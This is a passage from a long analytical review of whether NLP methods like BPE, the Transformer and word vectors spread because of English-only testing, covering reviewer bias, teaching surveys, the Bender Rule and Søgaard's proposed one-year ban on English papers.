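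Lower perplexity did not improve speech recognition much. In *Morphology-Based Language Modeling for Conversational Arabic Speech Recognition*, Kirchhoff, Vergyri and colleagues (2005) started from a system that got 57.6% of the words wrong on one Egyptian Arabic test. Re-ranking its guesses with several models of word structure reduced this to 56.6%, and using a factored model earlier in the process reduced it to 56.1%. On a second test, the factored model made recognition slightly worse. Standard recognisers couldn't process factored words, so the researchers had to convert the model into an ordinary whole-word one, which lost some of its advantage.

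Kirchhoff and colleagues also review earlier attempts to split words in morphologically rich languages. In Turkish, splitting reduced the share of unknown words from 15% to 7% but raised the error rate from 34.1% to 37%. Splitting did not improve a Czech system. The Finnish recogniser's large improvement with automatically discovered word pieces shows that such methods could work, but researchers in 2005 had reasons for doubt that didn't depend on English.

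Researchers could build factored models with free software, so a lack of tools wasn't the obstacle. Bilmes and Kirchhoff added the models to the SRILM toolkit, and Kirchhoff, Bilmes and Duh (2008) wrote a tutorial. People had downloaded SRILM about 40,000 times by the time Stolcke, Zheng and colleagues published *SRILM at Sixteen* (2011). Stolcke and colleagues recommend factored models for languages such as Arabic, but they list neural networks and another type of model as the newer approaches with consistent gains and wider adoption. Factored models survived in niches such as speech that switches between two languages, where training text is scarce.

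This history gives some support to the claim about popularity. If most of the field had worked on Arabic or Turkish, researchers would have had more reason to build a recogniser that could process factored words. But the known results in the languages the method was meant to help include modest gains and a difficult design problem.

### Parsers built on English newspapers

The Penn Treebank contains English sentences that linguists have parsed by hand, and its best-known part comes from the *Wall Street Journal*. Ruder and colleagues write that the treebank was part of the standard NLP experiment for many years.

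Michael Collins's influential 1997 parser was developed on the English Penn Treebank. It judges a possible phrase partly by its main word, so it can learn that *ate* is more likely to have *soup* as its object than *Tuesday*. When Collins, Hajič and colleagues adapted it to Czech in 1999, they got 80% of the links between words right, compared with 91% in English. Czech's many word endings and fairly free word order may explain some of the gap, but the two treebanks also differed, so the gap alone doesn't show that the design suited English better.

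Dubey and Keller's 2003 study of German is better evidence because it compared parsers within one language. Parsers that used main words had succeeded in English, but in German they failed to beat a simpler parser that ignored individual words. The researchers' tests suggested that a shortage of training sentences wasn't the reason. Dubey and Keller then changed the design so that the parser related each phrase to its neighbour rather than to the main word of the larger phrase, and this version beat the simpler parser.

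An idea that helped in English therefore had to change before it helped in German. But the better German parser was new, so nobody had rejected it for its English scores. This fits Bender's argument about intuitions more closely, since people working on English had less reason to think of that design.

Parsing also moved beyond English earlier than many other tasks. A shared competition in 2006 provided data in 13 languages for dependency parsing, which links each word directly to the word it depends on, even when related words are separated. Nivre and McDonald used this data for the parser that greatly changed the 2008 language counts. Dependency parsers became popular in the same period. Testing in many languages may have helped them, though they were also fast and their output was easy to use.

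### Word vectors before subwords

Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google introduced the word2vec methods in 2013 and tested them on nearly 20,000 English analogy questions. They also emphasised speed, reporting that training on 1.6 billion words took less than a day. Google released the code and a large set of English vectors. Ruder and colleagues attribute the spread of word vectors partly to how much of the English vocabulary these ready-made vectors covered.

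Alternatives based on parts of words already existed. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) cites work from 2013 and 2014 that built word vectors from characters or meaningful word parts. In 2016, Bojanowski, Mikolov and colleagues published the better-known version, which adds up vectors for runs of characters. This time the tests covered nine languages.

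Whole-word vectors were popular for about three years before one of their inventors helped publish a version that handled word endings better. English may have contributed to the delay, since it has few endings and whole-word vectors covered it well. But English scores alone would not have ruled out the new version, which did better on two of its four English tests and only slightly worse on the other two. Nobody could see this until the method was built, and a developer working on Czech would probably have felt the need for it sooner.

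### Byte pair encoding came from translation

Philip Gage published BPE in 1994 as a way to compress files. Sennrich and colleagues adapted it to split words because neural translation programs could handle only 30,000 to 50,000 different words. They built systems that translated from English into German and Russian, and gave compounding and agglutination as reasons to split words. Of the 100 rare words they examined in their German text, 56 were compounds.

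They considered several alternatives that earlier translation researchers had used, and compared them on 100 million words of German:

| Way of splitting words | Different units | Units in the whole text | Unknown units in a test text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 1,750,000 | 100 million | 1,079 |
| Splitting compounds | 1,100,000 | 102 million | 643 |
| Morfessor | 544,000 | 109 million | 237 |
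| Hyphenation rules | 404,000 | 186 million | 230 |
| Pairs of characters, with 50,000 common words left whole | 69,000 | 129 million | 34 |
| BPE | 63,000 | 112 million | 0 |

Morfessor produced a vocabulary more than ten times too large for the network, and some words were still unknown. Sennrich and colleagues rejected it for this reason, without testing how well the network translated with it. Their choice of BPE over a method based on word structure was therefore based on German data and the limits of neural networks in 2015.

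Translation scores didn't decide between BPE and pairs of characters either. The researchers used BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. A combination of eight networks translating into German scored 24.2 with whole words and a dictionary, 25.3 with character pairs and 24.7 with the better version of BPE. The scores for Russian were 22.8, 24.1 and 24.1. BPE was ahead in both languages on a second measure, based on characters. Single networks differed by up to one BLEU point in development, so these gaps are small.

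BPE had practical advantages. It produced shorter sequences than character pairs, could spell almost any word, and had only one setting, the number of merges. Sennrich and colleagues included a short program for it in the paper. It also worked when it split words in odd places. One system split *Forschungsinstituten* ("research institutes") into *forsch*, *ungsinstitu* and *ten*, instead of after *Forschungs*, and still translated it correctly.

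Every system in these experiments translated out of English. The better version of BPE learned its merges from English and the other language together, so that it would split a name the same way in both. For Russian, the researchers had to convert the text to Latin letters, learn the merges and convert them back. Neither German nor Russian builds words as Turkish does, and the researchers went beyond their evidence in believing that the method would suit most language pairs.

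WordPiece, the related algorithm in BERT, is even less English in origin. Google's Schuster and Nakajima described it in 2012 in work on Japanese and Korean voice search. *Improving End-to-end Speech Recognition with Pronunciation-assisted Sub-word Modeling* (2018) reports that translation researchers borrowed WordPiece from voice search, and that neural translation drove the later interest in word pieces. Developers of English language models then adopted these tokenizers, and Bostrom and Durrett found that they mostly didn't report a comparison. So English scores don't explain how BPE first caught on, though probably nobody saw a reason to replace it once it worked well in English models.

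### The Transformer was a translation system

BERT, GPT and nearly all later language models use the Transformer, a neural network design from Google. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it with results on translation from English into German and French. It scored 28.4 BLEU for German, two points above the best earlier system, and 41.8 for French, half a point above.

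The researchers chose between versions of the design on an English–German development set. For example, they compared different numbers of "attention heads", each of which learns its own way of relating words to one another. One head gave 24.9 BLEU, eight gave 25.8 and 32 gave 25.4. The final model used eight or sixteen heads, depending on its size. The researchers based these decisions on the quality of German output, although German is closely related to English.

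The only test entirely in English in "Attention Is All You Need" was parsing sentences from the Penn Treebank. The Transformer came close to the best systems but didn't beat them. Trained on the treebank alone, it scored 91.3, compared with 91.7 for a recurrent network that built grammatical trees and 93.3 for another version of that network. The researchers had done little tuning for this task. Still, someone who chose designs by English parsing scores in 2017 would have preferred a recurrent network.

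The case for the Transformer also rested on speed. Earlier recurrent networks read a sentence one token at a time, so 50 tokens took 50 steps. The Transformer compares every token with every other token at once, which suits graphics processors because they do many calculations in parallel. If *n* is the number of tokens and *d* the number of values that represent each one, the work in a layer grows as *n*²*d*, compared with *nd*² for a recurrent network. With *n* = 50 and *d* = 512, that is about 1.3 million operations, compared with 13 million. The smaller version of the Transformer trained in 12 hours on eight processors and already beat all published systems at translation into German.

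Those advantages don't depend on English, and the Transformer may even transfer better across languages than its predecessor, the LSTM. Ruder and colleagues cite experiments in which attention-based parsers transferred better to distant languages than LSTM-based ones. English tests mattered more at the next stage, when GPT and BERT used the Transformer for general language tasks and were compared on GLUE. By then, translation researchers had shown that the design worked.

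### Models that read characters or bytes

A model can also read text one character or byte at a time, without a tokenizer. Two papers from 2016 argued for this approach in translation. *A Character-Level Decoder without Explicit Segmentation for Neural Machine Translation* argues that a rare form of a word shares most of its spelling with common forms, so a network that reads spelling can apply what it has learned about the common forms to the rare one. *Fully Character-Level Neural Machine Translation without Explicit Segmentation* adds that a single system could recognise word parts that several European languages share. Both papers base their arguments on languages with more word forms than English.

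In *Why don't people use character-level machine translation?*, Libovický, Schmid and Fraser (2021) reviewed the literature and ran their own experiments. They found that teams almost never entered character-level systems in the main translation competitions. In the experiments, these systems still struggled to match ones that used word pieces. They handled misspelled input better, but were no better at handling new word forms, which supporters had claimed as an advantage. Character-level translation seems to have failed to spread because it didn't perform well enough, rather than because English tests unfairly excluded it.

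Developers have since revived the idea for language models. Google's ByT5 (2021) processes text as bytes and was trained on about 100 languages. Its developers tested it in English and many other languages, and found it more robust to spelling errors than a similar model with a tokenizer, but slower. Meta's Byte Latent Transformer (2024) reduces computation by grouping bytes into longer units when the next byte is easy to predict. Its developers compared it with Llama 3 mainly on English tasks and computer code, with some translation tests.

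The main obstacle to byte-level models is the computation they require. If 50 tokens become 250 bytes, the number of comparisons between positions in a Transformer layer increases 25-fold, because it grows with the square of the length. The computation required also varies by language, because scripts such as Khmer need more bytes per character than English. Google and Meta have built byte-level models, but the general-purpose models in the 2026 comparisons described earlier, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen, use tokenizers.

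If byte-level models replace tokenizers, the reasons may again be mixed. Researchers first argued for models that read characters in order to handle languages with many word forms, but efficiency on English text and code could decide whether companies switch.

### Awards and rankings

Awards are indirect evidence of what the field values. Seven of the eight papers that won the ACL's Test-of-Time awards in 2021 and 2022 tested only on English, though that is no more than English's usual share at the conference. Ruder and colleagues list no language for the eighth, so none of the winners tested a method on any other language. One winner, a 2010 paper by Turian and colleagues on word representations, helped lead to word vectors. But the awards honour influence years after publication, so they can't show whether English results caused that influence.

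Søgaard (2022), in *Should We Ban English NLP for a Year?*, gives more direct evidence of how English scores attract attention. The ACL's wiki ranked "state of the art" programs for labelling parts of speech by their accuracy on the English Penn Treebank. Its lists for finding noun phrases and answering questions also used English data. Søgaard argues that such lists make good English results important for a researcher's visibility.

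A programmer who needed a part-of-speech tagger could have taken the first one on that list, even for work on another language. Nobody has measured how often this happened. One documented example of a similar choice is Dasgupta and Ng's program for four languages, which they built on the winner of the English part of the Morpho Challenge.

### Other reasons why methods spread

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't better than its rivals. The Transformer is an obvious candidate, because it made efficient use of widely available graphics processors and so could train on more text in less time. It would have had the same advantage in a field centred on Turkish, so if hardware explains its success, the test language probably made little difference.

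Simplicity better explains why BPE became popular. A team could apply it to any text with a short program and one setting, while a factored model needed a grammatical analysis of every word and a search through billions of designs. That difference would have mattered for Turkish too, but researchers working on Turkish would have gained more from the extra work and might have been more willing to do it.

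The supply of data helps explain the popularity of word vectors, which needed only raw text. Søgaard doubts that a shortage of data explains the field's focus on English, arguing that GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of text and that at least 100 languages have that much available. He bases this on an estimate that each of these languages has more than two million web pages. Two million pages would have to average 20 kilobytes of text, or over 3,000 words of English, to reach 40 gigabytes. His claim probably holds for Turkish or Polish but looks optimistic for those of the 100 languages with the fewest pages. It also concerns only raw text, whereas parsers and factored models needed sentences or words with grammatical labels.

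Koch, Denton and colleagues studied another possible cause in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021) and found that machine learning researchers working on a given task increasingly concentrated on a few datasets, many from a few elite institutions. When everyone uses the same few tests, peculiarities in their language, subject matter or answer errors have more influence. If the field had concentrated on a few datasets of Turkish newspaper text instead, it might have fitted its methods to that text.

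English could still have had an influence through these factors. People write software and label data for the languages they study, and methods that need those resources then look convenient. A factored model was awkward to use partly because recognisers were built for whole words, which had worked well for English. It is therefore hard to say how much of a method's convenience came from the method itself and how much came from earlier work on English.

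### How to test the claim

Researchers could repeat an old comparison of methods on a different set of test languages. Whole-word, factored and Morfessor-based n-gram models would be good candidates, because the programs still exist and modern computers could train thousands of versions quickly. A team might take ten languages, including English, Turkish, Finnish and Chinese, and use the same amount of translated text in each. For each language, it would choose the method and settings that worked best on that language, then score them on the other nine.

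Each method would need the same number of tuning attempts. Otherwise, the method that researchers had already worked on more would have an advantage, and much of the past work on whole-word models was on English. The team should also record each method's training time and the labelled data it requires, since a user in 2005 would have weighed these against accuracy. Repeating each run with different samples of text would show which differences are due to chance.

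The comparison should include choices made by testing on every other language, as well as on English. If a choice made on Finnish served the remaining languages just as badly as one made on English, the problem would be testing on a single language, whichever it was. English would be a special problem only if choices made on it were worse than most.

Such an experiment would show which method the field should have picked, but popularity also depends on how people respond to results. Researchers could study this response by describing two methods to developers and asking which they would build on. A randomly chosen half would see English scores that favour the first method, and the rest would see the same scores labelled as Turkish. If 65% chose the first method when the scores were labelled as English and 50% when they were labelled as Turkish, a study with about 170 people in each group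 would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Neither experiment can include methods that nobody has invented. To test whether working on English limits which methods researchers come up with, an organiser could give some teams only Turkish data during development and others only English data, with the same task and deadline, then run all the resulting programs on languages none of the teams had seen.

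## Citations, peer review, teaching, and proposals to change them

A researcher in Istanbul may care more about Turkish than about English and still work on English, because papers on English are quicker to write or easier to publish. If most researchers face the same pressures, English can remain the default even if nobody prefers it. Citations, reviewers, university courses and the supply of data could each push researchers toward English. The proposed remedies range from requiring papers to name the languages they study to banning papers on English for one year.

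### Citations and economic demand

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, checked whether papers that study more languages get more citations. They searched papers in the ACL Anthology for language names and looked up each paper's citation count. To make old and new papers comparable, they ranked each one only against papers from the same event and year. The number of languages in a paper did not help predict its rank.

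A team that spends an extra month testing its parser on Turkish and Finnish therefore shouldn't expect more citations. People tend to skip extra work that brings no reward, even when it isn't penalized. The statistical model allowed the effect of the number of languages to vary by research area, so the result is better evidence against a general reward than against one in a particular area such as translation.

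The result also can't show whether English papers have an advantage, because a paper on English alone and a paper on Turkish alone both count as covering one language. Søgaard cites the 2022 version of this study as showing that papers on languages other than English get fewer citations. The 2021 version contains no such comparison, so the claim needs better support.

Blasi and colleagues also tried to predict how many papers each language gets from either its number of speakers or the size of their economy. They estimated the economy by giving each language a share of its country's GDP equal to its speakers' share of the population. Nahuatl's 1.7 million speakers make up about 1.3% of Mexico's population, so Nahuatl got 1.3% of Mexico's GDP. The economic measure predicted better. It improved on a model with neither measure by 437 points on their scale of predictive accuracy, compared with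 367 for the number of speakers.

They estimate that nearly eight times as many people speak Bengali but not English as speak German but not English. Yet they found 25 studies of translation from German into English and 33 from English into German, compared with two from Bengali into English and none from English into Bengali.

There is fairly good evidence that languages whose speakers have more wealth get more research, but it doesn't show that demand explains the size of English's lead. Wealth could have this effect through university budgets, companies' markets or the amount of text online, and a correlation can't separate these. English is also only one data point in an analysis of all languages.

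### How reviewers treat papers on other languages

Bender wrote in The Gradient in 2019 that reviewers often consider work on other languages "language specific" and therefore less important. She added that they mistake the best result on English for the best result on the task. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?*, by Barkhordar and colleagues, measures how often reviewers make unfair comments about a paper's language.

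The researchers began with 529 passages from real reviews. At least three people with a background in NLP read each passage, with access to the whole paper, and decided whether the reviewer had judged the paper by its language instead of its merits. These readers labelled 73 passages as negatively biased, 17 as positively biased and 439 as unbiased. The researchers had picked many of the passages because language models flagged them as possibly biased, so these numbers don't show how common bias is.

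They then tested six language models on the same passages. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a macro F1 of 87.37. Macro F1 is the average of the F-scores for the three labels, so the rare labels count as much as the common one. A program that always answered "unbiased" would be right 83% of the time but have a macro F1 of 30.23.

Finally, they ran Gemini on 15,645 reviews of papers from 2023 to 2025:

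| Language of study | Reviews | Reviews with a flagged comment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 12,125 | 45 | 0.4% |
| One other language | 676 | 100 | 14.8% |
| Several named languages | 1,913 | 80 | 4.2% |
| Several languages, not fully named | 595 | 2 | 0.3% |

Gemini was about 40 times as likely to flag a comment in a review of a paper on a single non-English language as in a review of a paper on English. Even so, it flagged nothing in about 85% of the reviews of papers on a single non-English language. Among these languages, Chinese has the most reliable figure, 10.5% of 352 reviews, because the others have fewer than 50 reviews each.

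In 62% of the negative comments that people had labelled, the reviewer asked for tests in more languages, although the paper had never claimed to cover them. One reviewer complained that the authors had tested a method only on Chinese and not on other languages written without spaces. In 16%, the reviewer played down the work's importance, for example by calling a study of Ancient Greek too narrow. In another 12%, the reviewer demanded a reason for the choice of language ("Why restricting it to Sanskrit?"). In the remaining 9%, the reviewer treated English as the standard, for example by suggesting adding English annotations because English is more widely applicable.

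Bias can also favour a paper. One reviewer wrote, "More work in low-resource languages is always good", without discussing the work itself. For papers on a single language other than English, Gemini flagged 71 reviews for negative comments and 31 for positive ones. The rate for negative comments alone is 10.5%, about 30 times the rate for English papers.

Gemini's errors could change these ratios a great deal. If it wrongly flagged one in 300 reviews of papers on English, nearly all of the 45 flagged reviews could be mistakes. The same error rate would account for only two or three of the 100 flagged reviews of papers on another language, but errors may be more common in those reviews, since more of them discuss language. Gemini was also given only the title, abstract and review, so it could misclassify a fair request as unfair if the authors claimed generality only in the body of the paper.

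The type of contribution is another possible explanation. Reviews of dataset papers had the highest rates of flagged comments of any type, 2.2% for negative comments and 1.1% for positive ones, and papers on other languages may more often present datasets. Barkhordar and colleagues didn't separate the effect of contribution type from that of language. But if only the type of contribution mattered, even a group made up entirely of dataset papers would have a rate of about 3.3%, far below 14.8%.

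Most of the papers were accepted, so the true rate of bias may be higher if unfair reviews lead to rejections. The study doesn't show whether they do, because it counts comments without linking them to scores or decisions. For a researcher choosing a language, whether unfair reviews lead to rejections matters more than how common they are.

### Asking for more languages

Bender advises authors who claim that a method works across languages to test it on several unrelated ones. A reviewer who follows her advice can ask for such tests, a request that Barkhordar and colleagues count as bias.

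Suppose one team tests a parser on English and presents it as a general method, while another tests one on Korean and presents it as a parser for Korean. A reviewer asks both to test on Japanese too. The request is fair to the first team, because its claim goes beyond its evidence, but biased against the second, which claimed nothing about Japanese.

This definition is reasonable, but it could produce part of the gap by itself. If English papers claim generality more often, a perfect classifier would flag more of the requests made to non-English papers even if reviewers asked both groups for more languages equally often. Barkhordar and colleagues don't report how many fair requests each group received.

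Comments other than requests for more languages are easier to compare. The reported percentages imply 24 such negative comments on papers about one language other than English and three on English papers. Seven of the 24 ask for English, which would not apply to an English paper. That leaves 17 comments in 676 reviews of papers about one other language, compared with three in 12,125 reviews of English papers. The numbers are small, but reviewers seem to question the choice or importance of other languages more often than they question English.

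A reviewer could judge both parsers by whether the tests support the claims. The Korean team would then have nothing to add, while the English team could test more languages or say that its results apply only to English.

### The first exercise in a course

Students may learn to treat English as the default before they write any papers. Ruder and colleagues asked teachers of introductory NLP courses about the first experiment they present, and received 71 responses. More than three quarters used English data. The most common task, named by 31.9% of respondents, was sentiment analysis (telling favourable texts from unfavourable ones).

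Fewer than a quarter of the teachers were native English speakers. In about two thirds of the classes, most students shared a native language other than English. Teachers of these classes could have used film reviews in that language, in which students would notice mistakes more easily, but most used English. This suggests that convention and ready-made materials affect the choice of language more than the teacher's native language does.

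The same pattern appears in textbooks. The researchers looked up the first experiment in each of five textbooks published between 1999 and 2019. Four of these experiments used English, and the fifth matched words between English and French sentences.

The survey is decent evidence of what students see first, although the teachers who replied may differ from those who didn't. It is weak evidence that early exposure influences later research, because Ruder and colleagues only suggest this, and students who begin with English might well move on to other languages in the second week. A large course could test for this influence by giving half its students Turkish data and half English data for the first exercise, then recording which languages they choose for their final projects.

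### How a default sustains itself

Hovy and Prabhumoye (2021), in *Five sources of bias in natural language processing*, name research design as a source of bias, alongside data, annotation, text representation, and models. Elsafoury and Abercrombie (2023), in *On the Origins of Bias in NLP*, summarise Hovy and Prabhumoye's argument as a self-fulfilling prophecy in which most research is on English, so researchers produce more English data, which makes further research on English easier. Hovy and Prabhumoye also blame a lack of diversity in research groups. The teaching survey suggests that more diverse groups might not be enough, since teachers with other native languages also mostly chose English.

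A simple model with invented numbers shows how a field can stay with English even if every researcher prefers another language. Suppose working on a language is worth 10 points multiplied by its share of existing datasets and results, which save time and allow comparisons. Every researcher prefers Turkish, and gets 4 extra points for working on it. If English has 80% of the existing work and Turkish has 20%, English is worth 8 points and Turkish is worth 2 + 4 = 6, so everyone chooses English.

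They would each get 14 points instead of at most 10 if the existing work were in Turkish, but nobody gains by switching alone. Turkish becomes the better choice only when English's share falls below 70%.

Søgaard simulated a related loop among the users of a product. He started with 55 users, five from a disadvantaged group, and trained a small model on their data. Each group then grew in proportion to how well the model worked for it. In his four artificial datasets, the performance gap between the groups widened over time, though the company in his example had expected the smaller group to catch up. Søgaard assumed that performance drives growth, so the simulation illustrates the loop but does not show that real products follow it.

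Held, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *A Material Lens on Coloniality in NLP*, looked for a similar effect in published research. They compared where authors worked and which languages were studied across 2,447 papers on datasets, 4,940 on methods and 97 from industry, and concluded that inequality grows as researchers build on earlier work. But all the dataset papers came from LREC, which covers an unusually wide range of languages, so the choice of conference may explain some of the difference. The groups also cover the same years, whereas a direct test would follow individual datasets to see who builds on them.

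Held and colleagues also note that research on a language can grow without its speakers gaining much influence. Work on the languages of the Soviet Union surged between 1960 and 1980, as did work on Middle Eastern languages between 2000 and 2010, but the number of researchers based in those regions did not increase to match. Outside demand can evidently overcome the field's preference for English for a while, at least when a government has a strategic interest.

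### What the Bender Rule would change

The mildest reform asks authors to name the language they study. In November 2018, frustrated by papers that presented English datasets without clearly naming the language, Bender reminded computer scientists on Twitter that "natural language" is not a synonym for English. In March and May 2019, Nathan Schneider, Yuval Pinter, Robert Munro and Andrew Caines independently came up with the names "Bender Rule" and "Bender Clauses". They variously used these names to mean naming the languages in a paper, asking about the languages as a reviewer, and distrusting claims of language independence based on one language, and the first meaning is the one that lasted.

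Bender suspects that having a named rule to cite helped authors go against the social norm of leaving English unnamed. Many people thought it silly to name the language when the examples were obviously in English or everyone knew the dataset. But even a well-known dataset's name can mislead, because researchers usually call the English Penn Treebank just "the Penn Treebank" when there are also Penn Treebanks for Chinese and Arabic.

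If papers named the languages they study, readers could more easily compare their claims with their evidence. A reader who sees "we improve parsing of English" has more reason to ask whether the method works on Turkish than one who sees only "we improve parsing". Surveys of the field would also be more accurate, since about a third of the ACL papers that Ducel and colleagues labelled should have named a language but didn't.

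The rule wouldn't change how anyone chooses a method, because a team can still pick the best version on an English development set and then add the word "English" to its abstract. Bender calls naming the language the bare minimum. With Batya Friedman, she proposed "data statements", which also describe the variety of the language, how the researchers selected the texts, and who wrote and annotated them.

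Naming the languages a paper studies may even make biased review comments more likely. In the review data, Gemini flagged such comments in 4.2% of reviews when a paper named its several languages, and in 0.3% when it didn't fully name them. Barkhordar and colleagues suggest that authors who are vague about their languages may avoid awkward questions, though Gemini may also have missed bias when it couldn't tell which languages a paper studied. Conferences could remove the incentive to be vague by requiring every author to fill in a language field on the submission form.

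### Five excuses for inequality

Søgaard thinks the field needs stronger measures. In *Should We Ban English NLP for a Year?*, he takes five common justifications for unequal incomes from a 2018 study of executive pay and applies them to NLP, including its preference for young, urban users who adopt new technology early.

| Justification | How it applies to NLP | Søgaard's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | English has plenty of data and a large market that gives quick feedback. | Favouring opportunities creates more of them, without limit, and other languages often have enough data. |
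| Desert | Early users give time and effort to testing products. | These users are mostly young, urban and well educated, so rewarding them feeds a vicious circle. |
| Procedure | Companies and laboratories may choose their own research. | The field already limits that freedom through its ethics rules. |
| Need | Some groups need special technology, such as simplified text for people with dyslexia. | None. He accepts this one. |
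| Reference | Other technologies also reach English-speaking markets first. | Like opportunity, this could justify inequality for ever. |

Søgaard's reply on procedure shows that conferences may restrict research, but not that they should restrict work on English. Ethics rules mostly target harmful uses, and a better English spam filter harms nobody directly. He acknowledges that his motive is inequality rather than safety, so his case depends on how much English research takes away from other languages.

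He also discusses a defence based on the philosopher John Rawls, who accepted inequality when it improves the position of the worst-off. On this view, a focus on English is fair if it eventually leaves speakers of other languages better off than a more equal approach would. Søgaard objects that such benefits are hard to predict. There have clearly been some, since the design of BERT worked well in Turkish, but nobody knows whether Turkish speakers would have gained more if the field had divided its attention more evenly.

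### Is a shortage of data the main cause?

Søgaard's reply on opportunity depends on his claim that a shortage of data is not the main reason for the focus on English. His estimate of the available raw text looked optimistic for the smaller of his 100 languages. A different test is to compare how many datasets and tools a language has with how many papers study it. The table combines Bender's 2019 catalogue figures with the papers on a single language in the 2023–25 review data:

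| Language | Resources in the catalogue | Papers on that language alone |
|---|---|---|
| English (including American English) | 1,082 | 6,152 |
| German | 216 | 18 |
| French | 180 | 8 |
| Chinese | 103 | 178 |
| Japanese | 103 | 14 |

If the number of papers were proportional to resources, German would have about 1,200 papers instead of 18. Chinese has the same number of resources as Japanese but nearly 13 times as many papers. A shortage of data therefore seems a poor explanation for English's lead over these languages.

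The comparison is rough because the catalogue counts a small word list and a huge treebank equally, and much work on German appears in papers that cover several languages. Some research also appears outside the main conferences. Blasi and colleagues mention that the Japanese NLP society published 396 papers at its own conference in 2020. But these corrections would have to be enormous to bring the figure for German near 1,200.

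Most of the world's languages do have too few datasets. A team can't easily test a question-answering system in Somali, which had two datasets when Joshi and colleagues checked. Held and colleagues cite a study in which researchers who build models named data availability as a major factor in choosing what to work on. That fits the table if researchers look for the datasets their rivals use, most of which are in English, rather than for any usable data.

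Søgaard's claim therefore holds up fairly well for German, French and Japanese, and badly for Somali. Even where it fails, data is scarce partly because of earlier neglect. Collecting more data would help, but judging by the German figures, researchers wouldn't necessarily use it.

### A quota, a tax or a one-year ban

Søgaard takes his three proposals from climate policy. Under a quota, the ACL would limit the number of English models or papers and give each laboratory an allowance to use or sell. A tax would raise conference fees for English papers, lower their review scores or make them ineligible for awards. Under a ban, conferences would automatically reject English papers for a year, much as some cities close their streets to cars on certain Sundays. He tentatively prefers the ban as the least intrusive and bureaucratic option.

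He argues that researchers would adapt quickly. Many would have to report results on different data, and some would have to label new data, but he expects this to take limited effort. ACL 2022 accepted 702 papers, and he thinks a similar number of papers on other languages would be a big step towards correcting the imbalance.

The effort depends on how much data is available. A team working on German could find a suitable dataset quickly, while a team working on Somali might spend most of the year building one. A ban would therefore tend to move research from English to the languages with the next most data.

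In the model of a stuck field, a ban works only if it lasts long enough. Suppose the field has published the same number of papers each year for ten years, 80% of them on English. After one year without English papers, English's share would fall to 8/11, or 73%. This is still above the 70% at which people switch, so everyone would return to English. A second such year would reduce its share to 8/12, or 67%, and researchers would stay with Turkish. In a growing field, the latest year would count for more, so a single year might be enough.

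But the result changes if researchers spread out across many languages. Suppose they like nine other languages as much as Turkish, and after two years these ten languages share the remaining 33% of the work equally. Working on one of them is worth about 0.3 + 4 = 4.3 points, while working on English is worth 6.7. Researchers would go back to English unless they concentrated on a single alternative, and Chinese would be the obvious candidate. A short ban could then create a second default without helping most languages.

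A tax could last longer. In the original model, with English at 80%, any charge above 2 points immediately makes Turkish the better choice, and the conference could drop the charge when English fell below 70%. Setting the right amount would be much harder in practice, because nobody has measured these values. Under a quota, rich companies could buy up allowances, leaving English research to the laboratories that already have the most influence.

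Søgaard admits in a footnote that authors could get round a ban by machine-translating an English dataset. He expects the community to discourage this, because researchers know the flaws of machine-translated data, and he thinks a ban would help even if some people cheated. A dataset translated into Turkish does still test whether a method can handle Turkish word forms, though not what a system knows about Turkey.

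Bender's argument has a more serious loophole. A team could develop its method entirely on English, run the finished system once on Turkish and publish only the Turkish results. The paper would obey the ban, although English had guided every decision. To close the loophole, a conference would have to ask which data the team used for development and trust the answer.

Automatic rejection would also need a reliable way to identify which languages a paper studies. Gemini was 93% accurate in the review study, and at that rate it would mislabel about 245 of the more than 3,500 submissions to ACL 2020. Conferences could instead ask authors to declare the languages they studied and have reviewers check their answers.

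Søgaard considers how the ban would affect students, who have less time than their professors to recover from a lost year. He thinks most students would adapt faster than company laboratories. If many would suffer, he suggests giving each institution a small allowance of English papers, which would make the ban resemble his quota.

### Rewards for other languages

Conferences could reward work on other languages instead of punishing work on English. In *GlobalBench*, Song, Khanuja and colleagues blame the neglect of some languages partly on poor incentives and offer a growing collection of benchmarks that tracks progress across languages.

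Any such scheme has to decide how much credit each language is worth. Blasi and colleagues propose a formula. Let *u*ₗ be the score of the best system in language *l*, as a fraction of the highest possible score, and let *n*ₗ be its number of speakers. The world's overall score is then

*M* = Σ *d*ₗ *u*ₗ, where *d*ₗ = *n*ₗ^τ / Σ *n*ₖ^τ

and the second sum covers all languages *k*. The setting τ controls the weights. With τ = 1 every speaker counts equally, and with τ = 0 every language does.

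Suppose there are only two languages, with 100 million and 1 million speakers. One team improves the score in the larger language by 5 points, and another improves the score in the smaller one by 40. With τ = 1, the first team raises *M* by about 5 points and the second by 0.4. With τ = 0, they raise it by 2.5 and 20, and with τ = 0.5, by 4.5 and 3.6. Which team looks more successful depends on the weights, and choosing them is as much a political question as a technical one.

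This kind of score rewards better systems, regardless of who builds them or how they choose their methods. A large company could rank first by taking a design tested on English and training it on more languages. To address Bender's concern, a benchmark would also have to show whether a different method does better in each language.

### What the conferences have adopted

The ACL's conferences didn't adopt the ban, and more than three quarters of the papers in the 2023–25 review data studied only English. The conferences have mostly tried to change how reviewers behave. ACL 2021's *Reviewing Advice* lists work on a language other than English among the often invalid reasons to reject a paper. In a tutorial for reviewers, *ACL’23 Peer Review Process* warned that the same approach may be evaluated differently depending on whether it was tested on English or another language.

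ACL Rolling Review, which now handles reviewing for these conferences, gives reviewers a list of common problems, partly because doctoral programmes seldom teach reviewing. Barkhordar and colleagues report that its guidelines warn against dismissing a paper because the authors tested only on a language other than English. All the comments that Gemini flagged date from after the 2021 advice, so written guidance hasn't ended the practice. The rates look slightly lower in later reviewing rounds, but the mix of conferences changed too much for a firm conclusion.

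In 2026 the organisers began offering reviewers REVAS, an optional program that comments on draft reviews. According to ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026), it flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews during a first trial in March. By May it checked for 10 of the 17 bad habits in the guidelines. It didn't check for breaches of the rule about languages, but it did check for calling a topic too niche and asking for an extra experiment, so it may still catch some comments that break that rule.

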